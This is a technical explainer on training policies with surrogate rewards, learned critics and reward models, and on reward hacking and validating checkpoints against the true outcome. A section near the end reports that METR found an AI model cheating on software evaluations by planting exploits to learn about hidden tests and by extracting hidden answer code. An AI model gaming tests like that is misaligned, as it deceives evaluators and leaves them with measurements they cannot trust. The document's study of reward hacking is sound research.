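Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner that stores estimates of Q(s, a) makes the same updates with potential-based bonuses as it would without them if its initial estimates were based on the potential. Shaping is therefore equivalent to changing the learner's first guess, which can reduce the experience it needs or, if the guess is bad, increase it.

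### Choosing a potential

If the potential is an initial guess at each state's value, the ideal potential is the expected return from that state under the best policy. Klassen notes that every state then has an optimal shaped value of zero, which would make learning easy. A designer who knew these returns would already have solved the game, but a rough estimate can still help.

The slides describe two estimates from the 1999 paper. In the simpler task, an agent crosses a grid to a goal, losing 1 point per move. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. The potential is minus the number of rows and columns still to cross, divided by 0.8. A square eight moves from the goal has a potential of −10, because the agent should need about ten attempts.

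The other task requires the agent to collect four numbered flags in order before it reaches the goal. Distance to the goal would be a poor guide, since the next flag may lie in the opposite direction. The potential instead uses the number of subgoals completed, n, and an estimated number of steps, t:

Φ = −t × (4.5 − n)/5.

If t is 20, collecting the second flag raises the potential from −14 to −10. The state has to include the flags collected so far, or the bonus would depend on more than the state.

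A language model can also write the reward by reading the simulator's source code, finding the variables that describe the state, and combining them in a function. The trainer then trains a policy with that function, measures how often the policy achieves the true outcome, and gives the model the results so it can revise the function.

A model-written reward can contain the same loops as a human-written one. Asking the model for Φ instead of the bonus avoids this problem, because the training code can then compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and set Φ to zero whenever a game ends. Mistakes in the model's formula may still slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best, provided that Φ depends only on the state and is bounded.

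If the trainer tries many reward functions and keeps the best, luck can also make that one look better than it is. Suppose 16 reward functions each produce a policy that wins half its games, and the trainer tests each policy on 20 games. The best of the 16 will win about 70% of its test games on average, although it is no better than the others. The trainer can avoid this overestimate by testing the chosen policy on new games.

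## Learning a differentiable predictor of the outcome

A designer can train a network on played games to estimate the expected return from each state, rather than guessing it. When the outcome is a win or a loss, the network estimates the probability of winning, which can change smoothly from state to state. The network, called a critic, is also differentiable in its input, so it can provide the gradient that the real outcome lacks.

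### From results to probabilities

Suppose the player records each shot's aim and whether it scored, then trains a network to predict the result from the aim. Each label is 0 or 1, so it isn't obvious why the network should learn the smooth probability of scoring, P(θ), instead of a step function.

The reason is that the same aim sometimes scores and sometimes misses. Consider all the shots from one aim, let p be the fraction that score, and let v be the network's prediction there. The average squared error is

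p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest when v = p. The other common loss, cross-entropy, is

−p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v),

and its slope with respect to v is (v − p)/(v(1 − v)). The slope is negative when v is below p and positive when v is above it, so this loss is also smallest at v = p.

Absolute error does not have this property. Its average is p + (1 − 2p)v, a straight line in v, which is smallest at v = 0 if p is below one half and at v = 1 if p is above it. A network trained on absolute error would therefore learn another step function. For example, it would predict 0 at an aim of 2, where the chance of scoring is 0.157.

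Squared error and cross-entropy are both minimised in expectation when the prediction v equals the true probability of winning, p, but gradient descent corrects mistakes at different speeds under each. Most critics end in a sigmoid, v = S(u), where u is the predicted log-odds of winning. The slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to u is v − p, while that of the squared error is 2(v − p) × v(1 − v). If a network predicts 0.999 when p is 0.16, the first slope is 0.84 and the second is 0.0017, so gradient descent would take far longer to correct the mistake with squared error.

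Squared error can still work well. Jaeger and Geiger used it to train an image classifier that predicts the reward for each of ten labels and chooses the label with the highest predicted reward. The classifier labelled 95.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.1% for the same network trained with the standard cross-entropy loss.

The derivation assumes many games from each state and a network flexible enough to fit them. In chess, few positions occur twice, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. The target also depends on who played the recorded games. A position that a beginner wins 30% of the time may be a certain win for a master, so the critic's predictions become outdated as the policy improves.

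### Comparing predictions or following their slope

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017, uses a critic without differentiating it with respect to the board. Its network takes a position and returns a predicted result between −1 and 1, along with a probability for each move. To choose a move, the program explores continuations under the real rules, evaluates the positions it reaches, and averages the evaluations that follow from each move. It then trains the network to predict the final result and to imitate the moves the search preferred.

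The search only needs the critic to rank positions correctly, so the critic's slope doesn't matter and the board can be discrete. Looking ahead also corrects some of the critic's errors. If the critic overrates a position that loses in three moves, a search that reaches the end of the game will find the loss. However, a search must try actions one by one, which is impractical when an action consists of thousands of continuous numbers.

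The alternative is to pass the critic's gradient to the policy. Jaeger and Geiger describe the simplest form, the deterministic policy gradient. The critic Q(s, a) predicts the return after action a in state s, and the policy chooses a = π(s). The policy's parameters then follow

dQ/dθ = (dQ/da) × (da/dθ).

Training alternates between fitting the critic to observed rewards and updating the policy by gradient ascent on the critic's prediction. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy never has, such as the correct answer to a question.

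In the shooting game, this works only if the action is the aim. If the critic takes the aim as its input, the wobble comes afterwards, so the ideal prediction is the smooth P(θ). If it takes the push after the wobble, nothing random remains, and the ideal prediction is the score itself, which has a slope of zero except where it jumps. A network fitted to that score would smooth the jumps, but the resulting slope would come from the network's shape rather than the game. A critic's slope comes from the game only if something uncertain happens after the critic makes its prediction.

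Stochastic value gradients, introduced in 2015, extend the chain by one step. The next state is s′ = f(s, a, ε), where ε is the noise. With the noise held fixed, the gradient of the critic's prediction V(s′) is

(dV/ds′) × (ds′/da) × (da/dθ).

The function f can be known exactly or learned from data. *On Many-Actions Policy Gradient* (2022) contrasts methods that backpropagate through a learned f with MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which also learns to predict how the game proceeds but uses the predictions for tree search.

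### Rewarding a language model through its embeddings

In October 2026, stochastic value gradients were the basis of a way to train a language model on pass-or-fail answers. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, worked with ELF, a model with 105 million parameters that doesn't write one token after another. It starts with random numbers at every position of the answer and gradually turns them into embeddings, usually over 64 steps. At each step it estimates the finished embeddings x, and the next state is

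z′ = λz + ηx + ψε,

where z is the current state, ε is fresh noise, and λ, η and ψ are fixed numbers for that step. Only after the last step does the model turn each embedding into a token. A program, the verifier, then checks the answer and returns 1 or 0.

Every operation before the decoding into tokens is differentiable, but the decoding and the verifier block the gradient. Han and colleagues therefore train a critic that takes the embeddings at an intermediate step and predicts the chance that the verifier will accept the final answer. The critic is a copy of the model's network plus a small network, or head, that makes the prediction. Its loss is the cross-entropy between its predictions and the verifier's results.

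To update the policy, the trainer runs the model up to a random step without computing derivatives, then differentiates one call to the model and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the critic's prediction. The memory needed therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps. One call is enough because the critic accounts for the remaining steps, and choosing the step at random samples from the steps' contributions to the full gradient. If the critic were exact, the average update would be the correct gradient for the range of steps from which the trainer chooses.

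That range is the middle of the process, steps 8 to 40 of 64. Early predictions contain little information. On one task, the critic's predictions correlated with the verifier's results at 0.44 after the first step and 0.94 after step 32. Predictions near the end are accurate, but by then the answer is nearly settled, and at the final state the true chance of success is again the verifier's step function.

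Han and colleagues built two critics. One averages the network's features over all positions and makes a single prediction from the average. The other predicts the final result separately from each position and then combines the predictions, so that each position gets its own direction. They compared these critics with a score-function estimator similar to GRPO on four tasks:

- Countdown: combine four or five numbers to reach a target.
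- Sudoku: complete a 9 × 9 grid.
- Knights and Knaves: work out which of four to six characters always lie.
- Game24: use four numbers to make 24.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for GPT-2 after its own reinforcement learning. GPT-2 is an older model of similar size that generates text token by token.

| Task | Supervised tuning only | Sampled gradient | Critic, one prediction | Critic, one per position | GPT-2 |
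|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 42.8 | 42.6 | 47.4 | 49.7 | 60.9 |
| Sudoku | 64.0 | 67.9 | 64.1 | 68.7 | 0.8 |
| Knights and Knaves | 68.2 | 71.4 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 92.8 |
| Game24 | 44.0 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 46.7 |

The second critic gave the best results for the flow model on every task. On Sudoku, it beat the sampled gradient by less than one point, and the first critic did worse than the sampled gradient. When Han and colleagues swapped the two critics early in a Game24 run, each policy moved towards the level usually reached with its new critic, which suggests that the critic's design caused the difference.

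They also tested the gradients before any reinforcement learning. They split a batch of Game24 answers in half, averaged the gradients in each half, and measured the cosine between the two averages, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. With 2,048 answers, the cosine was 0.97 for the critic's gradient and 0.00 for the sampled one. GPT-2's sampled gradient reached 0.34, so the score-function estimator was not the only cause of the 0.00. ELF adds noise to every number in every embedding. Over 63 noisy steps, with 56 answer positions and 512 numbers in each, a single Game24 answer involves about 1.8 million random numbers, and the estimator multiplies all of them by the same pass-or-fail result.

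Both halves used the same critic, so their agreement doesn't prove that the direction is right. The researchers therefore also took one large step along each gradient and measured accuracy on new problems. The critic's gradient raised accuracy by about 4 points, while the sampled gradient raised it by 1 to 2 points, which was within the margin of error. The critic's step raised accuracy only with the optimiser's usual rescaling of each parameter. Without this rescaling, a step of the same length reduced accuracy to zero.

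The size of the benefit is less certain than it looks in the main table. The run with the sampled gradient made a third to a fifth as many network calls on most tasks, though giving it the longer sampling process raised its Game24 accuracy by only 3.5 points. A version closer to standard GRPO, which reuses each batch, reached 50% to 51% on Game24, reducing the critic's lead from about 11 points to 7 or 8.

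The gain on Knights and Knaves is weaker evidence, because Han and colleagues deliberately started from an early version of the supervised model. Four more passes through the training data took that model to 99.7% without reinforcement learning. Sampling answers from the early version, keeping those the verifier accepted and training on them reached 99.6% after five rounds, without a critic. The same procedure reached only 46.4% on Countdown after four rounds, so the critic helped there.

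The policy's gains can also depend on how it generates answers. On Countdown, the critic raised accuracy by about 8 points with the 64-step process used in training, but by only half a point with a 16-step process. Training the policy on its own accepted answers carried most of the gain over to the 16-step process. All the results come from one small model and four artificial tasks with exact verifiers, and GPT-2 still did better on two of the tasks.

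### Surrogates fitted near the current parameters

A critic predicts the outcome from a state. A trainer can also fit a network that predicts the objective directly from the parameters, which requires no access to the states inside a black box. Fischer and Ritschel (2024), in *ZeroGrads*, developed this approach for computer graphics, where a program turns parameters into an image and the objective is the difference from a reference image. Their method repeats four steps:

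1. Try parameter settings close to the current ones, and run the program on each.
2. Compare each output with the reference image.
3. Update the surrogate so that it better predicts a smoothed version of the objective near the current settings.
4. Move the parameters along the surrogate's gradient.

The smoothing averages the objective over Gaussian noise, as evolution strategies do. Sampling close to the current settings keeps the surrogate accurate where the trainer uses it, and a poor fit elsewhere does not harm training.

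In the shooting game, suppose the player tries aims around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, takes one shot at each and fits a straight line to the scores. The line's slope is the covariance between score and aim divided by the variance of the aims. This is essentially the evolution strategies estimate with the average score as a baseline, so fitting a straight line to one batch adds nothing to that method. The slope averages about −0.23, against a true slope of −0.24.

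ZeroGrads can do better because it updates the same surrogate throughout training. Results from earlier batches remain in the network and smooth out noise in the latest ones. Fischer and Ritschel report using the method on problems with up to 35,000 variables, but they don't claim to outperform specialised renderers that compute their own derivatives.

A learned surrogate can also replace the measure used to evaluate a model. *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions* (Patel, 2023) does this for a model that reads words in photographs. The usual measure, edit distance, counts the letters one must insert, delete or replace to correct a prediction. The usual training loss rewards confidence in each correct letter, so it can differ greatly between two predictions with the same number of mistakes. Patel trained a network to imitate edit distance, alternating between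 updates to this surrogate and updates to the reading model. Further training with the surrogate improved the total edit distance by up to 39%. A later version, which removed examples on which the surrogate was inaccurate, performed better than the first.

### Two gradients inside a learned game

The Dreamer agents learn a model of the whole game, called a world model, which predicts the next state and reward after each action. They then train the policy on games generated by this model. Because the world model is a neural network, the trainer can backpropagate through these generated games even if the real game is a black box. The trainer can also treat them as sampled games and use the score-function estimator.

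The first version of Dreamer, in *Dream to Control* (2019), trained the policy by backpropagating from the critic through the world model. According to *TransDreamer* (2022), this gives a less noisy gradient than REINFORCE. The second version tried both backpropagation and REINFORCE. It used discrete states and actions, so backpropagation needed the straight-through estimator, which is biased. The researchers expected the policy to improve faster at first with this biased gradient, but to end up better with REINFORCE's unbiased one. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari video games, where actions are discrete, and that backpropagation worked substantially better for continuous control.

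Later work hasn't always kept this split. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which uses the same settings for continuous and discrete actions, and a later revision of the paper uses sampled gradients for both. Backpropagation is still used, though. *DiffDreamer* (2026) combines a DreamerV3-style world model with a differentiable simulator to control a drone, and emphasises the gradient flowing through the imagined trajectories.

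A world model is useful with either estimator because it provides simulated games for the policy to practise on. Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) learned from recordings of the video game *Minecraft* and trained its policy entirely inside the world model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which requires a long sequence of tasks, without playing the real game during training.

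The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that if the policy reaches states where the model is inaccurate, following the gradients may lead it to behaviour that works only inside the model. A policy trained with sampled gradients can exploit the same errors, because it is also trained to maximise the model's reward. Backpropagation also relies on the model's slopes, which can be wrong even where its predictions are accurate, as with SHAC's critic.

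### Through the goal and out the other side

Suppose the shooting player takes many shots from aims of 1, 2 and 3, all to the right of the centre, and fits the simplest common predictor, a sigmoid of a straight line. The best fit under cross-entropy is

V(θ) = S(1.65 − 1.72θ).

| Aim θ | True chance | Predicted chance | True slope | Predicted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.029 | −0.054 | −0.049 |
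| 2 | 0.157 | 0.144 | −0.238 | −0.212 |
| 1 | 0.477 | 0.484 | −0.345 | −0.429 |
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.839 | 0 | −0.232 |
| −1 | 0.477 | 0.967 | +0.345 | −0.055 |
| −2 | 0.157 | 0.994 | +0.238 | −0.010 |

At the three aims with data, the predictions are within about 0.013 of the true values, and the slopes have the right sign. But in all the data, shots aimed further left score more often, so the prediction keeps rising however far left the aim moves.

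A player who starts at 2 and follows the predictor with a step size of 1 reaches the centre, the best possible aim, after six steps, but the seventh step continues left. After 15 steps the aim is past the left post, and after about 60 it is near −2, where the predicted chance is 99.4% and the true chance is 15.7%. The predicted score rises at every step, so the training objective does not show that the policy is getting worse.

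A more flexible predictor doesn't solve the problem. Adding a θ² term lets the predictor match the true chance exactly at all three aims, but its highest point is then at θ = −1.7, still outside the goal. It predicts 85% there, while the true chance is 24%. Collecting more shots from the same three aims wouldn't help, because the predictor is wrong at aims where there are no shots.

The usual remedy is to keep taking real shots from the current aim and refit the predictor to them. Once the aim passes the centre, moving further left lowers the number of goals, and a predictor fitted to the latest shots predicts more goals to the right. But if the player also keeps old shots, and equal numbers come from each side of the centre, the best straight-line fit is flat. The player therefore needs to discard old shots or use a predictor with a peak.

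Han and colleagues observed the same failure in their language model. When they stopped updating the critic during reinforcement learning on Game24, accuracy on new problems rose to 49.3% and then collapsed to 0.5%. In the training batches, the critic's predicted log-odds of success rose from about 3 to over 80, which is near certainty, while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Training the critic on more answers before freezing it didn't prevent the collapse. When they instead refitted the critic's head after every policy update, accuracy peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%.

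Their method raises the critic's log-odds instead of its probability, which makes refitting more important. The slope of the probability shrinks as the prediction approaches 1. This slows learning, and switching to the probability lowered accuracy on Game24 by 4 points. But in the shooting game, the smaller slope also makes the player move away from the goal more slowly. With the log-odds, every step moves the aim 1.72 to the left, so three steps take it from 2 to about −3.2.

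### Image generators and their reward models

Image generators provide the most evidence on training a policy with the gradient of a learned reward. Their reward models learn from people's choices between images. An image is a list of continuous numbers, and both the reward model and the generator are neural networks, so the gradient can pass from the score to the generator's parameters. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names ReFL and DRaFT as methods that use this gradient.

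Most of these generators start with noise and refine it over many steps. As *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes, backpropagation first computes the slope of the reward model's output with respect to each pixel of the finished image. It then carries these slopes back through the later steps to an earlier one, where they form a "gradient image" with the same format as the noisy image, and from there into the generator's parameters. The paper itself instead uses finite differences, which it relates to the gradient of a smoothed reward.

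A reward model's slope may point towards changes that raise the score without improving the picture. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give the wrong label. They propose that the risk is greatest where the reward is sharp, meaning a small change to the image can greatly reduce its score. In one training run, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with the score from PickScore and −0.67 with the score from ImageReward, two reward models that the run didn't train on.

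Their remedy trains on the worst score within a small distance of the image. They approximate it by moving the image x a distance ρ against the reward's gradient g:

lowest nearby reward ≈ r(x − ρ × g/|g|).

Optimisation is then less likely to settle on an isolated peak, because the points around it have low scores. The method also changes the generator's parameters in a similar way before computing each update. The table shows average scores for the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one set of prompts. All the runs trained on the reward model HPS, so the other two scores serve as independent checks.

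| Method | HPS (trained on) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT with flattening | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL with flattening | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |

DRaFT and AlignProp raised the HPS and ImageReward scores but slightly lowered PickScore, so the two judges gave conflicting results. ReFL improved all three scores without any remedy. Flattening raised the HPS score as well as the others, so it also seems to have made the optimisation more effective, and preventing exploitation may not account for all of its benefit. The judges are themselves reward models and may share some of HPS's errors. Kim and Sim also asked people to compare the images, but they treat the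 results as supporting evidence because there were only 17 participants.

Flattening wouldn't help the shooting player, because the predictor V(θ) has no sharp peaks. Its worst value within a distance ρ of θ is V(θ + ρ), which still rises as θ decreases. Flattening addresses narrow errors near the data, but the player's error is a broad trend that continues far beyond the data.

*GARDO* (2025) addresses this second kind of error, in which training can quickly push a generator towards images that the reward model scores unreliably, so that the score rises while quality falls. Earlier methods, like DRAKES, penalise departures from the original generator, which can also slow learning and discourage useful exploration. *GARDO* uses several reward models and treats strong disagreement between them as a sign that their scores for an image are unreliable. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward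 Alignment* (2026), which also uses several reward models, reports that earlier methods of maximising a reward directly exploit reward models in the same way.

Disagreement between predictors would give the shooting player some warning of error. The two predictors fitted to aims of 1, 2 and 3 differ by at most about 1.3 percentage points at those aims, but by 14 points at −2, where one predicts 99% and the other 85%. The true chance there is 16%, so both predictors are much further off than the gap between them suggests.

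## Checking the trained policy against the true outcome

Two surrogates can agree and both be wrong, so surrogates alone can't show that a policy is good. The trainer can test the policy by running it for a thousand games under the real rules and counting the wins, even when those rules provide no useful gradient.

### An acceptance procedure

The trainer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and plays test games with each copy under the original rules. In these games, thresholds are hard again, the policy plays whole moves instead of mixtures, and only the final result counts. The trainer removes any noise that served only to smooth the objective but keeps noise that is part of the game, such as the shooter's wobble. The test games need new random numbers and, if possible, opponents that the policy hasn't trained against.

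A win rate p measured over n games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, this is 5 percentage points for 100 games and 2.5 for 400. Test games don't require gradients, so they usually take little compute compared with training.

The trainer then plots the surrogate and the win rate on the same chart. The table below gives invented numbers for a policy trained on relaxed rules at a temperature of 1. The third column shows scores for the same checkpoints at a temperature of 0.1, without further training.

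| Updates | Surrogate, temperature 1 | Surrogate, temperature 0.1 | Wins in 400 real games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 48 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 124 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 188 | 47% |
| 3,000 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 232 | 58% |
| 4,000 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 228 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 196 | 49% |
| 6,000 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 152 | 38% |

The surrogate rises throughout training, but the win rate peaks at 3,000 updates. The drop to 57% is small enough to be chance, because the difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points. At 5,000 updates, the win rate is 9 points below its peak, or about 2.6 standard errors, so the trainer should stop there. A few hundred more games with both checkpoints could confirm that the fall is real. The trainer then returns to the checkpoint from 3,000 updates and measures its win rate again on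 new games, as when choosing the best of several reward functions.

The trainer should also check whether the surrogate and the win rate rank the checkpoints in the same order. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The seven checkpoints form 21 pairs, and the rankings agree on 14 of them, so tau is (14 − 7)/21 = 0.33. However, tau is 1 for the first four checkpoints and −1 for the last four, a reversal that the overall value doesn't show. Agreement among the best policies matters most because the trainer has to choose between them.

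Scoring the checkpoints at a lower temperature helps explain a fall in the win rate. In the table, the low-temperature score falls along with the win rate, which suggests that the policy has learned to exploit the softness of the rules. Training could then resume from the best checkpoint at a lower temperature. If the low-temperature score had kept rising, the cause would more likely be something else, such as a rule that the designer translated wrongly. It is best to compare policies with each other at each temperature, because lowering the temperature can raise a policy's score even when it misses the goal. In the earlier game with a trap, lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 raises the relaxed reward from 0.15 to 0.24 at −1.56, which is outside the goal, but from 0.11 to 0.66 at the centre.

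Finally, the trainer needs a baseline policy, trained on the true outcome by a score-function method with the same amount of computation. Computation is a fairer measure than the number of updates, because an update that differentiates the whole game can take several times as long. The total should include computation spent on tuning the temperature or the bonus weights. If the baseline wins as often as the policy trained on the surrogate, the surrogate has added a source of error for no benefit. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), in which an AI agent writes reward functions for control tasks, compares rewards in a similar way. It trains a policy on each candidate reward for the same fixed budget, and keeps the task's success criterion separate from the reward that the policy maximises.

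### How often the true outcome falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true reward rises and then falls as a policy gets better at maximising a substitute. For each of a set of small simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid or moving through a tree of choices, they drew two rewards at random. They treated one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make the substitutes. They then computed policies that maximised each substitute more and more strictly. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

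Real surrogates aren't random blends, so this figure doesn't predict how often a designer's surrogate will fail. In other tests, researchers wrote plausible but flawed rewards by hand, and maximising them led to worse behaviour in 5 of 9 settings.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true reward geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, and all the possible lists together form a solid with flat faces. Optimising the surrogate first moves the policy through the solid in a direction that usually raises the true reward as well. When the policy reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

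They use this picture to derive a stopping rule for a trainer who can't measure the true reward but knows a limit on how far it differs from the surrogate. The rule provably avoids the fall in true reward, but it often stops too early and gives up 10% to 44% of the reward on average. A trainer who can play real games doesn't need to be so cautious.

### Why some policies always get the wrong order

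A better surrogate can make such failures rarer, but there is a limit to what careful design can achieve. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they put some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two rewards, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

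If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an improvement in one never makes the other worse. Ties are allowed.

The paper's theorem shows that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. The abstract omits the second case. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking, as does potential-based shaping. Neither case helps a designer who wants a surrogate simpler than the true outcome but still safe to maximise.

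A version of the shooting game with three pushes and no wobble shows why. The pushes stop the puck at 0, 1.1 and 3, and the policy chooses them with probabilities p, q and s. With the goal relaxed at a temperature of 1, the average rewards are

true score = p

relaxed reward = 0.731p + 0.475q + 0.119s.

Suppose the probabilities of a goal (p), a near miss (q) and a wide miss (s) are all one third. The player raises q by 0.03, lowers p by 0.01 and lowers s by 0.02. The relaxed reward goes up by about 0.005, but the chance of scoring goes down by 0.01. The relaxed reward rises because it gives so much credit for near misses that the extra ones outweigh the lost goals.

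Both averages are linear in the probabilities, so each rises fastest in one fixed direction. Unless the two directions are the same, some small step raises one average and lowers the other. If a policy gives every push a positive probability, we can change it slightly in any direction that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, including this one. In longer games the average return is not linear in the probabilities of individual moves, but it is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that small changes to the policy can change these frequencies in every possible direction, so the same argument works.

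The relaxed reward can rank policies wrongly however low the temperature is. A puck that stops just outside the post gets a relaxed reward of just under 0.5, so a policy that always misses narrowly can outrank one that scores 45% of the time and otherwise misses by a long way.

### What a smaller set of policies changes

If the player has to choose one push and stick to it, the conflict disappears. The relaxed reward scores the pushes 0.731, 0.475 and 0.119, and the true scores are 1, 0 and 0, so the relaxed reward never reverses their true order. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is an unhackable surrogate that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the proof: the policies' lists of action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. The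 theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer's own surrogate is unhackable. For example, at a temperature of 2, the relaxed game with a trap ranks two fixed stopping points in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues show that the impossibility result still holds if we consider only good policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because each set contains policies that can change slightly in any direction and remain in the set.

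A policy with few parameters can be safe from reward hacking. In the original game the player controls only the aim θ, and the average of −x² is −(θ² + 1). This average and the chance of scoring both fall as the aim moves away from the centre, so they always rank aims in the same order. Letting the player also control the size of the wobble is enough to make the surrogate hackable. Aiming at 2 with a wobble of 0.1 gives an average of −4.01 and almost never scores, while aiming at 0 with a wobble of 3 gives a lower average of −9 but scores 26% of the time.

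Relaxing the rules for moves raises a similar problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and compares two versions of the rules that determine the next state. If the policy can take small steps in every direction, the two versions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. The paper also bounds this disagreement. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the two versions' probabilities for the next state differ by at most 0.01 in total variation distance. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and when the two versions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the gaps in return can't both exceed about 0.83. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest return is 100 and the limit rises to about 50, so the guarantee is weak in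 long games. The theory assumes finite numbers of states and actions, so it applies to a relaxed game with continuous states only by analogy.

These results show that bad pairs of policies exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it also counts complicated policies that do well on the true reward and badly on the surrogate, which training is unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive and argues that a good definition should separate reasonable surrogates from rewards unrelated to the true one. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Ranking saved checkpoints by real results provides this validation for the policies that training produced.

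### When the coded outcome misses the intention

The acceptance procedure compares the surrogate with the outcome that the rules compute. But those rules are also code, and they can differ from what the designer wanted. A policy can exploit a faulty test for winning, just as the boat in *CoastRunners* exploited the game's points.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, found many such exploits when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model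 it had tested on the same software.

The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. METR reports a time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
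| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

This was a test, but using the same scorers as rewards in training would reinforce every cheat they accepted. Comparing the surrogate with the coded outcome wouldn't reveal the problem, because both would count the cheat as a win. Someone therefore has to examine a sample of the winning games, particularly after a sudden jump in the win rate.

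Trainers can also make the coded outcome harder to exploit. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the agent sees a written specification but not the tests that grade the new behaviour, so it can't write code that satisfies only those tests. Other tests check that existing features still work, and the reward is zero if the agent breaks any of them. Hiding the tests only helps if the agent can't access them, and GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to access some of them.

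### Giving a network its own reward to query

Even if the coded outcome is right, a policy trained on it doesn't necessarily pursue it in new situations. Training uses the gradient of the reward to change the policy's parameters, but doesn't store the reward in them. Suppose a shooter trains its aim, x, on the reward −x² until x is 0. The finished policy is just the number 0. If someone moves the goal to between 4 and 6, the policy still aims at 0, however accurate the gradient was.

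A system can pursue a reward that has no gradient. For example, a chess program can search for a win as it plays by looking ahead and checking the final positions against the rules, even though the rule for winning is a step function. Computing a gradient from a reward is therefore a different problem from making a system pursue that reward.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, asked how to solve the second problem when the designer knows the reward exactly. Training samples can't distinguish a reward r from another reward r′ that agrees with it on all of them. In the shooting game, r′ might also give 1 for any puck that stops beyond 50. If no training shot goes that far, r and r′ fit the data equally well, and the network may generalise either way. But the designer often has the code for r, so Hubinger asked how training could use that code other than by evaluating it on samples.

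One of his suggestions, which he credited to Nevan Wichers, was to put a differentiable copy of the reward inside the network. In the shooting game, the network could propose a stopping point, send it to a fixed module that computes r, and use the result to choose its push. If the reward is smooth, the module could also return the reward's slope. The copy has to be differentiable because training also adjusts the part of the network that forms the queries, and the gradient reaches that part through the module. For a win-or-loss outcome, the module would have to contain a relaxation, which brings back the errors of a surrogate.

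Hubinger also suggested:

- giving the network several copies of the reward with adjustable parameters, and training those too
- finding how the network represents the reward internally, and forcing that representation to match the real one
- training a language model to turn descriptions of rewards, in words or in a formal language, into good actions
- learning to predict how the game proceeds, as MuZero does, but planning with the known reward instead of a learned one.

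Matthew Barnett, who summarised the question for an AI alignment newsletter, leaned towards scepticism. He guessed that adding a copy of the reward to a current model would make it harder to train, but said he would be excited by a working method that did more than sample the reward.

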